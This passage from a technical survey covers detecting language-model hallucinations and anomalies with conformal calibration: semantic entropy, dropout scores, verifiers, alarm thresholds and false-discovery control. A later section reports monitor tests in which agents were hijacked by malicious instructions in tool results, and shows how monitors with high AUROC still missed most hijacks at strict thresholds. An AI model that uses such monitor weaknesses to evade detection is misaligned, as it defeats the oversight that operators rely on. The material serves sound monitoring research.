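The ten samples are generated in addition to the answer the customer receives. Grouping them one by one takes fewer entailment checks than comparing every pair. If a Tuesday answer comes first and the Friday answer last, the method compares 12 pairs and needs at most 24 checks, one in each direction, instead of 45 pairs and 90 checks. Most of the extra computation goes into generating the samples. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the increase at five to ten times the computation needed to answer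 once. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reduces this by using a Bayesian estimate and drawing more samples for harder questions, and matches the original method with 53% as many samples. If operators vary the number of samples this way, the calibration scores and live scores will be exchangeable only if they apply the same stopping rule to both.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, without conformal calibration. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The grouping step can cause false alarms. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

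The score is also fairly coarse. Ten answers can form only 42 patterns of group sizes, so the score can take at most 42 values and many outputs will tie. Another version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, which gives a finer scale but needs access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well.

Long answers take more work to score, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by mentioning different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. With two questions per claim, a seven-claim biography would need 42 extra answers.

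Semantic entropy describes the question rather than the answer delivered, so in the shop example it is 0.90 whether the assistant told the customer Tuesday or Friday. To score the delivered answer, an operator can use the share of samples that disagree with it, which is 0.4 for Tuesday and 0.9 for Friday. An earlier method, SelfCheckGPT, is similar. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and measures how much they vary, using overlapping word sequences, the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or a question-answering test.

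EigenScore uses the model's activations instead of its words. It computes the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, one for each sampled answer, and averages the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues. The result is high when the answers are spread out in many directions. Because EigenScore measures distance, it needs no yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. It needs access to activations as well as repeated runs.

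### How much dropout an answer tolerates

A perturbation score changes the model itself, whereas semantic entropy changes only the random draws. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents a perturbation score for models specialised in a single field. Unlike most research on heavyweight scores, it includes conformal calibration.

Dropout means switching off some of a network's neurons. Language models spread each concept over many neurons, and Gupta and colleagues expected this redundancy to be greater for questions within a model's specialism. Answers to familiar questions should therefore survive more dropout. The score works as follows:

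1. Generate the answer normally and list the 30 most active neurons in one layer at its last token.
2. Switch off five of them, generate the answer again and ask GPT-4o-mini whether the meaning has changed.
3. If it has not, switch off ten, then 15, and so on up to 30.
4. Record the dropout tolerance, which is the share of the layer's neurons that were off when the answer changed. The non-conformity score is one minus this share.
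5. Do the same in two other layers, turn each layer's score into a conformal p-value, and merge the three by doubling their average.

Doubling the average p-value keeps the false-alarm bound valid even though the p-values depend on one another. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 average 0.05, so the merged p-value is 0.10. With six dropout levels in each of three layers, one question can require 18 more answers and 18 comparisons by a second model.

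Gupta and colleagues tested the method on EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses posts about mental health. The anomalies were questions about COVID-19 research and general medical exam questions. The merged p-value had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91 on EYE-LLaMA and 0.95 and 0.96 on MentaLLaMA. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target at every threshold tested on EYE-LLaMA, but exceeded it at some of the highest thresholds on MentaLLaMA.

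With layer 7 alone, the raw score had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.73, while the p-values computed from it had 0.77 to 0.94. This gap is hard to explain. P-values preserve the order of the scores, apart from merging some neighbouring values, so calibration should leave AUROC almost unchanged. Something else must differ between the two versions, perhaps the treatment of answers that never changed.

Unchanged answers were common in the later layers. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, switching off up to 30 neurons in layer 7 changed 91% of answers, compared with 56% for layer 22. The method leaves a layer out of the average if the answer did not change there. This makes an alarm more likely, since an unchanged answer is a sign of normality. The proof for merged p-values also does not cover leaving some of them out. Giving the omitted layer a p-value of 1 instead would be safer.

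Gupta and colleagues found that dropout changed answers to multiple-choice questions more easily than other answers. One of the two anomalous collections consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, so part of the score's success on that collection could also come from detecting the question format.

Each layer's score has only six possible values. If more than 5% of normal questions change their answer at the first dropout level, no question can get a p-value below 0.05 from that layer. A strict alarm would need smaller steps, and so even more runs.

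### Verifiers

A verifier reads another model's answer, and its rating serves as the score. Reading is faster than writing because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The amount of computation depends on the verifier's size, and one as large as the original model needs roughly as much per token as that model did.

A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as a non-conformity score. A step-by-step reward model rates each step of a solution, so the operator has to combine several ratings into one. Taking the lowest rating judges a solution by its worst step. Multiplying the ratings penalises long solutions. For example, ten steps rated 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, even though no single step looks suspicious.

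Other verifiers check an answer against documents. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses an entailment model to find the document that best supports each sentence, and defines the score as one minus the lowest support among the sentences. If three sentences have support of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.90. The paper calibrates its scores to limit missed hallucinations instead of false alarms. *GridAnchor*, which checks claims about an energy network, calibrates its verifier separately for six types of claim because the range of scores for normal claims varies by type.

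The most flexible verifier is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model with instructions for rating answers. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested a judge that splits an answer into claims. The score is one minus the share of supported claims, so an answer with one claim can score only 0 or 1. In another version, the model rates its confidence in each of its own claims from 1 to 10, and the score is one minus a tenth of the average rating.

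A single grade from 1 to 10 has at most ten values, which can leave much of the false-alarm allowance unused. Suppose a judge grades 199 normal answers and gives 188 of them an 8 or higher, ten a 7 and one a 5. A new answer with a 7 has a p-value of 12/200, or 0.06, and one with a 6 has a p-value of 2/200, or 0.01. An operator who accepts 2% false alarms must let every 7 through, so the alarm is no more sensitive than one set at 1%.

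Averaging the grades from several runs gives a finer scale, as Bista and colleagues found with phishing emails. If the operator has access to the judge's token probabilities, one run is enough. For example, if the judge assigns probability 0.6 to grade 8 and 0.4 to grade 7, the expected grade is 7.6, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie.

A finer scale doesn't help if the judge rates good and bad answers much the same. Cherif tested answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) and found that the judge's scores barely varied. Asking the models to rate their own claims worked better, with an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 answers.

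A small streaming classifier falls between lightweight and heavyweight. It reads each token as the model writes it and updates its rating, so it can stop a harmful answer before the user has seen all of it. A 0.4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 5% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far more than a linear probe adds but far less than generating ten new answers would.

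A streaming classifier has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm during a long answer. To account for this, the operator can score each complete calibration answer by its highest rating. In live use, the alarm sounds as soon as the running maximum passes the threshold. The maximum can't fall later in the answer, so stopping early does not weaken the bound on false alarms per answer.

### Combining several scores

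Once a service has sampled 20 answers, computing further scores from them takes little extra work. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined four:

- Semantic entropy.
- Alpha semantic entropy, which groups the answers with a different algorithm.
- Lexical similarity, which adds up the word-sequence overlap between answers.
- The spectral eigenvalue score, which treats the answers as a network linked by degrees of similarity and estimates how many separate groups it contains. For the delivery example, if answers about different days had no similarity at all, this score would be 3.

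The method gives the question a conformal p-value for each score and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then compares the j-th smallest with

threshold_j = α / [(1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × j / K

where K is now the number of scores and ε is a small safety margin. The alarm sounds if any p-value is at or below its threshold. The sum in the denominator allows for dependence between the scores, which is strong here because all four use the same answers. With a large enough calibration set, the margin makes the false-alarm bound hold for most individual calibration sets, and not just on average over many.

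For four scores, α = 0.10 and a negligible ε, the thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.20 raise an alarm because the third, 0.035, is below the third threshold, 0.036. If the operator instead divided α by four and required a p-value of 0.025 or less, none of the four would raise an alarm.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the method on four models with 1,000 calibration questions. The table shows the range of detection rates across the four models at a false-alarm rate of 10%. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

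| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

The combination had the highest detection rate for three of the four models on TriviaQA and for none on CoQA. It mainly protects an operator against choosing a bad score. Lexical similarity was the best single score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA, and an operator could not have known this without labelled failures.

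These detection rates come without the method's guarantee, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds until the observed false-alarm rate met the 10% target instead of using the thresholds from the formula. They acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee. With the formula's thresholds, the method would probably have been stricter and caught fewer hallucinations.

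The labels also favour scores that measure variation. Under the rule that 18 of 20 answers must match the reference, a question with 15 good answers and five bad ones counted as a hallucination. Detecting this variation is easier than deciding whether the one answer a customer received is wrong.

### Errors that repeat and errors that models share

Resampling can't detect an error that appears in every sample. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. Every calibration score is then at least as high, so the conformal p-value is 1 and the answer won't raise an alarm at any false-alarm rate the operator accepts. Combining several resampling scores doesn't solve this, because they all depend on differences between the same answers.

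Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama series made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

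Models can often repeat the same error across runs. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models and examined the questions where all three answers were wrong. At least two of the wrong answers agreed in 59–77% of these cases for three of the models, and in 16–30% for the fourth. A score based on disagreement had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for other errors.

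Part of that contrast arises because agreement between the answers both defines the two groups and determines the score. Darshan and colleagues therefore also measured how much the full responses differed in wording and meaning. The gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

One false claim can make the next ones look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy for false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones. For example, a model that gives the wrong city of birth for a person may then name a school in that city in every sample.

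On small models, semantic entropy can be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif found this in the four small models, which phrased correct answers in different ways but converged on common misconceptions when they were wrong. Cherif reversed the score before reporting results, but an operator without labelled failures would have no reason to do so.

Perturbation scores may have a similar weakness, since a thoroughly learned misconception could survive as much dropout as a fact. Gupta and colleagues tested whether their scores detect unfamiliar questions, not wrong answers, so their results don't settle this. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), however, proposes detecting stubborn errors by gradient sensitivity, which measures how strongly small changes affect the model's output.

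A second model can catch an error that the first model repeats across runs, provided the second model does not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They then passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and averaged its score with that of a probe on the original model. When they tested the probes on a different dataset from the one used in training, adding the second model's probe raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

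Large verifiers from a different model series helped most. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, a probe on the original model had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, while adding Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same series, raised it only to 0.836. The 9.6% figure covers only one pair of models. Also, two models that learned the same popular misconception will still agree on it.

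### Training lightweight scores to imitate heavyweight ones

A service can also compute heavyweight scores only during training, then use a lightweight score that predicts them. Kossen and colleagues introduced this idea for semantic entropy in 2024. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the threshold that kept the values on each side as close as possible to that side's average. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations of a single run, at the last token of either the prompt or the answer.

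Training these probes requires questions but not their correct answers, since the labels come from the model's own samples. Kossen and colleagues found that the probes transferred better to new tasks than probes trained to predict correctness, but were less accurate than semantic entropy itself.

Later work applied the method beyond trivia. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to code, grouping programs that behave the same way even if they look different. It compares their behaviour using symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does with whole classes of inputs. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes on a web-searching agent's activations, taken after the agent has read the search results.

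Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and convert the answers to embeddings. They then train a small network to predict the whole distribution of these embeddings, rather than just a high or low label, from the activations at the end of the prompt. The spread of the predicted distribution is the question's score. The network can also score a particular answer by how improbable its embedding is, which is closer to what an operator needs for flagging individual outputs.

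This richer prediction was no better than simpler probes at detecting wrong answers. On TriviaQA, its AUROC averaged 0.708 over seven models, compared with 0.759 for a semantic entropy probe, 0.771 for a probe trained on correctness and 0.804 for semantic entropy itself. On the harder MMLU exam questions, the correctness probe did best, with 0.679 against 0.663 for semantic entropy. None of these results involved conformal calibration. An operator would have to calibrate the imitation on its own scores, using questions left out of its training, because a threshold set for semantic entropy does not apply to it.

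A probe trained to imitate a score also inherits that score's weaknesses. A semantic entropy probe learns to rate repeated errors as normal because they are labelled that way in its training data. A correctness probe is trained on examples of such errors labelled as wrong. In Tan and colleagues' tests, correctness probes that read the finished answer had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On other datasets the range fell to 0.69 to 0.79, which is still far better than the results for semantic entropy with 15 extra answers per question.

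## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping false alarms down

Calibration sets a score's alarm threshold from whatever normal outputs the operator supplies. Whether that threshold limits the right kind of reviewing work depends on decisions the operator makes before calibrating. For example, if three answers from the shop's AI assistant trigger alarms in one conversation, a reviewer will probably read the conversation once, so the alarms lead to one review rather than three.

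### Setting up an alarm

1. Choose the event to detect, such as an invented delivery date, and when to compute the score, such as before the customer sees the answer.
2. Choose the unit that costs something when an alarm sounds. It could be an answer, a conversation or a task that an AI agent attempts several times.
3. Collect normal units that are independent of one another and played no part in building the score. Ten answers from the same conversation do not count as ten independent examples.
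4. Score these units exactly as the live service will, with the same model, prompt, number of samples and stopping rule.
5. Choose the false-alarm rate and compute the threshold before looking at any test results.
6. Decide what an alarm triggers, such as a log entry, a human review, a second check or a blocked answer.

The work of responding to alarms limits the false-alarm rate an operator can accept. If reviewers can read 40 conversations a day and the service handles 8,000, the rate can be at most 0.5%, and even then reviewers would have no time left for real anomalies.

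*GridAnchor*, which checks AI agents' claims on a simulated electricity grid, illustrates why calibration data has to match live conditions. After an alarm, the system can correct the agents' planned action, leaving a safety margin for errors in its voltage predictions. The margin was meant to cover the error in 95% of corrections. When computed from clean data, it covered only 33%, because voltage estimates were less accurate in the steps that needed correcting. When recomputed from steps where corrections had taken place, it covered 95.6% on the test days.

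### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how much hidden anomalies in the calibration set reduce detection by raising the threshold. They compared several ways of handling a calibration set in which 3% of the images were anomalies, using six image datasets and a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

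| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Detection relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Highest-scoring 3% removed | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| 50 highest scores labelled, confirmed anomalies removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 50 random images labelled, only the normal ones kept | 0% | 0 |
| All anomalies removed (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Removing the highest scores without checking them also removes normal images that happen to look unusual. This lowers the threshold too far and raises the false-alarm rate to nearly three times the target. Labelling the 50 highest scores avoids this and recovers almost all the lost detection. Using the 50 labels to build a small clean set instead doesn't work, because an alarm set at 1% can never go off with so few examples.

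Bashari and colleagues' proof for selective labelling requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. Labelling 50 examples at α = 0.01 therefore requires about 5,000 calibration examples. In an experiment on other data, the method stayed within its target even when the number of labels exceeded this limit.

Hidden anomalies in the calibration set can also raise the false-alarm rate if their scores are low. Semantic entropy, for example, gives its lowest score to an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose 20 of the 199 calibration answers are such errors. The threshold is still the fourth-highest score, but a new normal answer is now ranked against only 179 other normal answers, so its chance of a false alarm is 4/180, or 2.2%, instead of 2%. The increase is small, but labelling the highest-scoring answers would not find these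 errors.

### Conformal risk control

Some costs are a matter of degree. If an alarm highlights suspicious claims within an answer, the operator may want to limit the average share of correct claims that it highlights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal calibration to costs like this. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration example i when the threshold is λ, let B be the largest possible loss, and let R(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration examples. The rule chooses the lowest threshold for which

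n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 examples, assuming the new example has the worst possible loss. If this average is at most α, then by exchangeability the expected loss on the new example is also at most α.

For a binary alarm, the loss on a normal output is 1 if its score is above λ and 0 otherwise, and B is 1. If k calibration scores are above λ, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 199 normal outputs for calibration and α = 0.02, k can be at most 3. The lowest allowed threshold is therefore the fourth-highest calibration score, the same threshold the conformal p-value gives. Ties don't affect this result as long as the alarm sounds only for scores strictly above the threshold.

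The rule works only if the loss never increases as the threshold rises. The share of correct claims that the alarm highlights meets this condition, but the share of highlights that are false alarms can increase, because a higher threshold might drop a real error and leave only a false alarm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one, which restores the guarantee but is very cautious if the loss fluctuates a lot.

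*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the condition matters because the guarantee depends on stability. Here, stability means that leaving one example out of the calculation never produces a threshold with a higher loss on that example. Losses that only fall as the threshold rises always have this property.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging model missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. With that much spread, the share must have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions.

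### Control on average and control with confidence

The bound is an average over calibration sets, but an operator normally has just one. If the normal answers are independent and have no tied scores, the true false-alarm rate of an alarm set at the r-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. With 199 answers and α = 0.02, r is 4 and the mean rate is 2%, but the operator's own rate has a 44% chance of being above 2% and a 15% chance of being above 3%.

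*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses this distribution to find a stricter threshold. The operator chooses a small probability δ and takes the largest r for which the false-alarm rate stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the operator with 199 answers has to use r = 1, so the alarm sounds only above the highest calibration score. This reduces the average false-alarm rate to 0.5% but will also reduce detection. With 1,000 answers, the operator could use the 13th-highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Controlling only the average rate would allow the 20th-highest.

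If there are too few examples, even the highest score isn't strict enough. It gives a false-alarm rate above α whenever all n normal scores happen to miss the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability within δ requires

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false-alarm rate | Minimum normal units, on average | Minimum normal units, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
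| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest samples that allow any alarm, and the alarm may still detect little. The confidence guarantee also requires independent units, whereas controlling the false-alarm rate on average requires only exchangeability.

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger version that adjusts the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every threshold at once. This is useful when the threshold depends on the live outputs, such as when an operator processes alarms in batches. The adjustment usually lowers the detection rate.

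### Several checks in one conversation or task

False alarms accumulate when one unit contains several checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives figures for other numbers of checks:

| Checks per unit | Chance of at least one false alarm |
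|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

In practice, checks on the same conversation are rarely independent. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and a normal conversation sets off either every check or none, the chance that it raises an alarm stays at 5% however many checks there are. If it never sets off more than one, ten checks raise that chance to 50%. The operator therefore can't use the false-alarm rate per answer alone to work out how many normal conversations will raise an alarm.

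The operator can solve this by scoring each calibration conversation by its highest-scoring answer, just as an answer can be scored by its highest rating from a streaming classifier. With 199 normal conversations and α = 0.02, the threshold is the fourth-highest of the 199 conversation scores. In production, the alarm sounds as soon as any answer exceeds this threshold. On average, at most 2% of normal conversations raise an alarm, however strongly the answers within them depend on one another.

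A threshold calibrated on whole conversations will be higher than one calibrated on single answers, so the alarm will catch fewer anomalies. Live conversations also need to be about as long as those in the calibration set. If customers start asking 30 questions instead of 10, each conversation has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### How monitors performed at fixed thresholds

Gao tested monitors with this kind of calibration, using thresholds designed to keep false alarms within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The four tests were:

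- **High-stakes requests.** The monitor had to recognise requests where a bad answer could do serious harm.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before it wrote anything.
- **Hijacked agents.** An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B had just read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry it out.
- **Browser agents.** The monitor predicted whether an agent using customer-management software would fail its task.

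For each test, Gao compared a monitor based on visible information, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two. The preset requirement was to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both settings. The table shows the results for the combination.

| Test | Normal units for calibration | AUROC | Detection at 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Detection at 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
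|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Browser agents | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

No monitor met the 80% requirement at both settings. For high-stakes requests, the small calibration set is probably part of the reason. With 69 units, the 5% threshold had to be the highest calibration score, and the actual false-alarm rate was far below the limit. Adding activations to the visible information still raised detection at the 5% setting, from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

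The hijacking test produced the largest gap between AUROC and detection. Each unit was a task that the agent attempted ten times. Gao measured false alarms on the 75 tasks with at least one safe attempt, and detection on the 38 with at least one hijacked attempt. Thirty-one tasks were in both groups. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC in this test, 0.92, for telling hijacked attempts from safe ones. But it caught none of the 38 tasks with hijacked attempts at its 5% setting, and four at its 10% setting.

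This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and hijacked attempts, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores. If those few score higher than nearly all hijacked attempts, AUROC barely falls, but the threshold is too high to catch more than a few of them. Running ten attempts per task makes this more likely, since the threshold has to account for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each task.

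Zero detections in only 38 cases is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore classed the test as having insufficient data.

The choice of unit also made a large difference. At the 5% setting, the monitor based on visible information detected 36% of positive cases in a later analysis that counted only the first attempt at each task, compared with 5% when there were ten attempts. The 36% is a rough estimate because only 14 cases were positive on the first attempt.

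At the 10% setting, the three main monitors for hijacked agents had actual false-alarm rates of 18.7–20.0%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more. Gao concludes that the two sets of tasks differed, so a confidence guarantee computed on the calibration tasks did not hold for the test tasks.

Gao set no threshold for browser agents because there were only 23 normal units, and a 10% threshold needed 29 and a 5% threshold needed 59. A report of zero false alarms would have been true but misleading, because the alarm could never have gone off.

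The monitor with the best AUROC may not give the best alarm. Gao retrained the refusal probe to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying the 10% version, so its success is only weak evidence.

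The two agent tests used a single small model, and Gao does not argue that activation monitors generally fail. The hijacking results give good support for the narrower conclusion that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still not provide a usable alarm.

### When anomalies are rare

Even a monitor that meets its targets can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service generates a million outputs, of which 0.1% are anomalous, and the monitor flags 70% of the anomalies and 1% of the normal outputs. It raises 700 true alarms from the 1,000 anomalies and 9,990 false alarms from the 999,000 normal outputs, so only about 6.5% of its alarms are real.

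In general, if π is the share of outputs that are anomalous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Better detection alone makes little difference. Even if the alarm caught every anomaly, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 70%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.07%. Setting a threshold that keeps the rate that low on average takes at least 1,400 normal outputs, and being 95% confident that it does takes about 4,300. The stricter threshold would also miss some anomalies that the old one caught, so the false-alarm rate would have to be lower still.

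### Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch

An operator who reviews outputs in batches can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of normal outputs that raise an alarm. A batch without alarms contributes a share of zero. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this rate as the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It resembles the rule for combining several scores of one output, but here each p-value belongs to a different output:

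1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the m outputs in the batch.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the false discovery rate the operator will accept.
4. Raise alarms for the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten outputs and q is 0.10. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on up to 0.10. If the four smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and 0.045 and the rest are above 0.10, the procedure flags three outputs. The threshold becomes more lenient as more outputs have small p-values, because a larger number of alarms can include a few false ones without exceeding the target share.

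Large batches need large calibration sets. With 199 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with q = 0.10, the first threshold is 0.0001, and the thresholds do not reach 0.005 until k = 50. At least 50 outputs would therefore have to score above every calibration example before the procedure could flag any. Flagging a single anomaly in a batch this size would require at least 9,999 calibration examples.

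All the p-values in a batch come from the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration set happens to contain few high scores, every normal output in the batch tends to get a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, provided the outputs themselves are independent.

The dependence does invalidate some other methods, such as Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large samples, a batch three times the size of the calibration set would raise the test's error rate from a nominal 5% to 20.5%.

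The false discovery rate is an average over batches, so the share of alarms that are false can be much higher in a single batch. If every output in a batch is normal, any alarm makes that share 100%. With q = 0.10, the procedure meets its target on such batches by raising no alarm in at least 90% of them.

GridAnchor treats about 300 claims in each 15-minute step as a batch and applies the procedure with q = 0.10. The false discovery rate was 10.7%, close to the target, in steps without injected errors, but 46.8% in steps with them. The rate rises because one wrong claim makes correct claims about the same grid look suspicious, so they no longer resemble those in the calibration set. Over all steps, the rate was 18.1%, but this average includes the many steps where the system flagged nothing, which counted as zero and made up the majority. In steps where it flagged at least one claim, an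 average of 85% of the flagged claims were false alarms.

The procedure was still far better than testing each claim separately at 10%, which gave a false discovery rate of 98.4% in a comparison on one training run. The flags are more useful for finding a suspicious message than for finding the wrong claim within it.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) offers an alternative for operators who want to know about the current batch. If there are no ties, the joint distribution of the p-values of normal outputs depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. Operators can therefore simulate it without any information about the outputs or the score. The simulations give an upper limit on how many normal outputs have p-values below each possible threshold, and these limits hold simultaneously at a chosen confidence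 level, such as 90%.

Suppose that, with 90% confidence, at most 20 normal outputs have p-values up to 0.01, and the operator finds 80 outputs in that range. If the operator flags all 80, at most 20 of the alarms (25%) are false, with the same confidence. The limit still holds if the operator tries several thresholds and picks one after seeing the results. Song and colleagues point out that doing this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, for example by raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 because there were too few alarms, invalidates its guarantee.

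### Alarms in a stream

A live service often has to release or block each answer straight away, so it can't wait for a full batch. Online versions of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure decide on each output without seeing later p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that this makes them more conservative in practice.

These methods typically spread an error budget over the stream and add to it whenever an alarm sounds, so the threshold for the next p-value can become very small during a long run without alarms. If it falls below 1/(n + 1), the smallest p-value that n calibration examples can produce, the alarm can't sound. Such runs are common when anomalies are rare, so a stream may need an even larger calibration set than a batch.

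An operator who can tolerate some delay could collect outputs for an hour and process them as a batch. The guarantee would then apply to the average hour, not to the day's alarms as a whole. For an alarm that must go off immediately, a fixed threshold for each conversation is simpler, although it doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Neither approach is designed to detect a gradual change in the whole stream, which calls for sequential tests.

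### Separate thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can meet its overall false-alarm target but still flag some kinds of normal output much more often than others. If the score is based on the least likely token, for example, most false alarms come from long answers. The operator can correct this by dividing outputs into groups, such as short and long answers, and comparing each new score only with calibration scores from the same group. Papers often call this Mondrian calibration. The bound on false alarms then holds within each group if the operator defines the groups without looking at the scores.

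GridAnchor calibrates separately for each of six types of claim. When its developers compared this with using a single shared calibration set, both methods had an overall false-alarm rate of 5.0%, at a target of 5%. But the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0% with the shared set, compared with 4.8% to 7.7% with separate sets. The system can still process all the claims in one batch, because p-values from different types are on the same scale.

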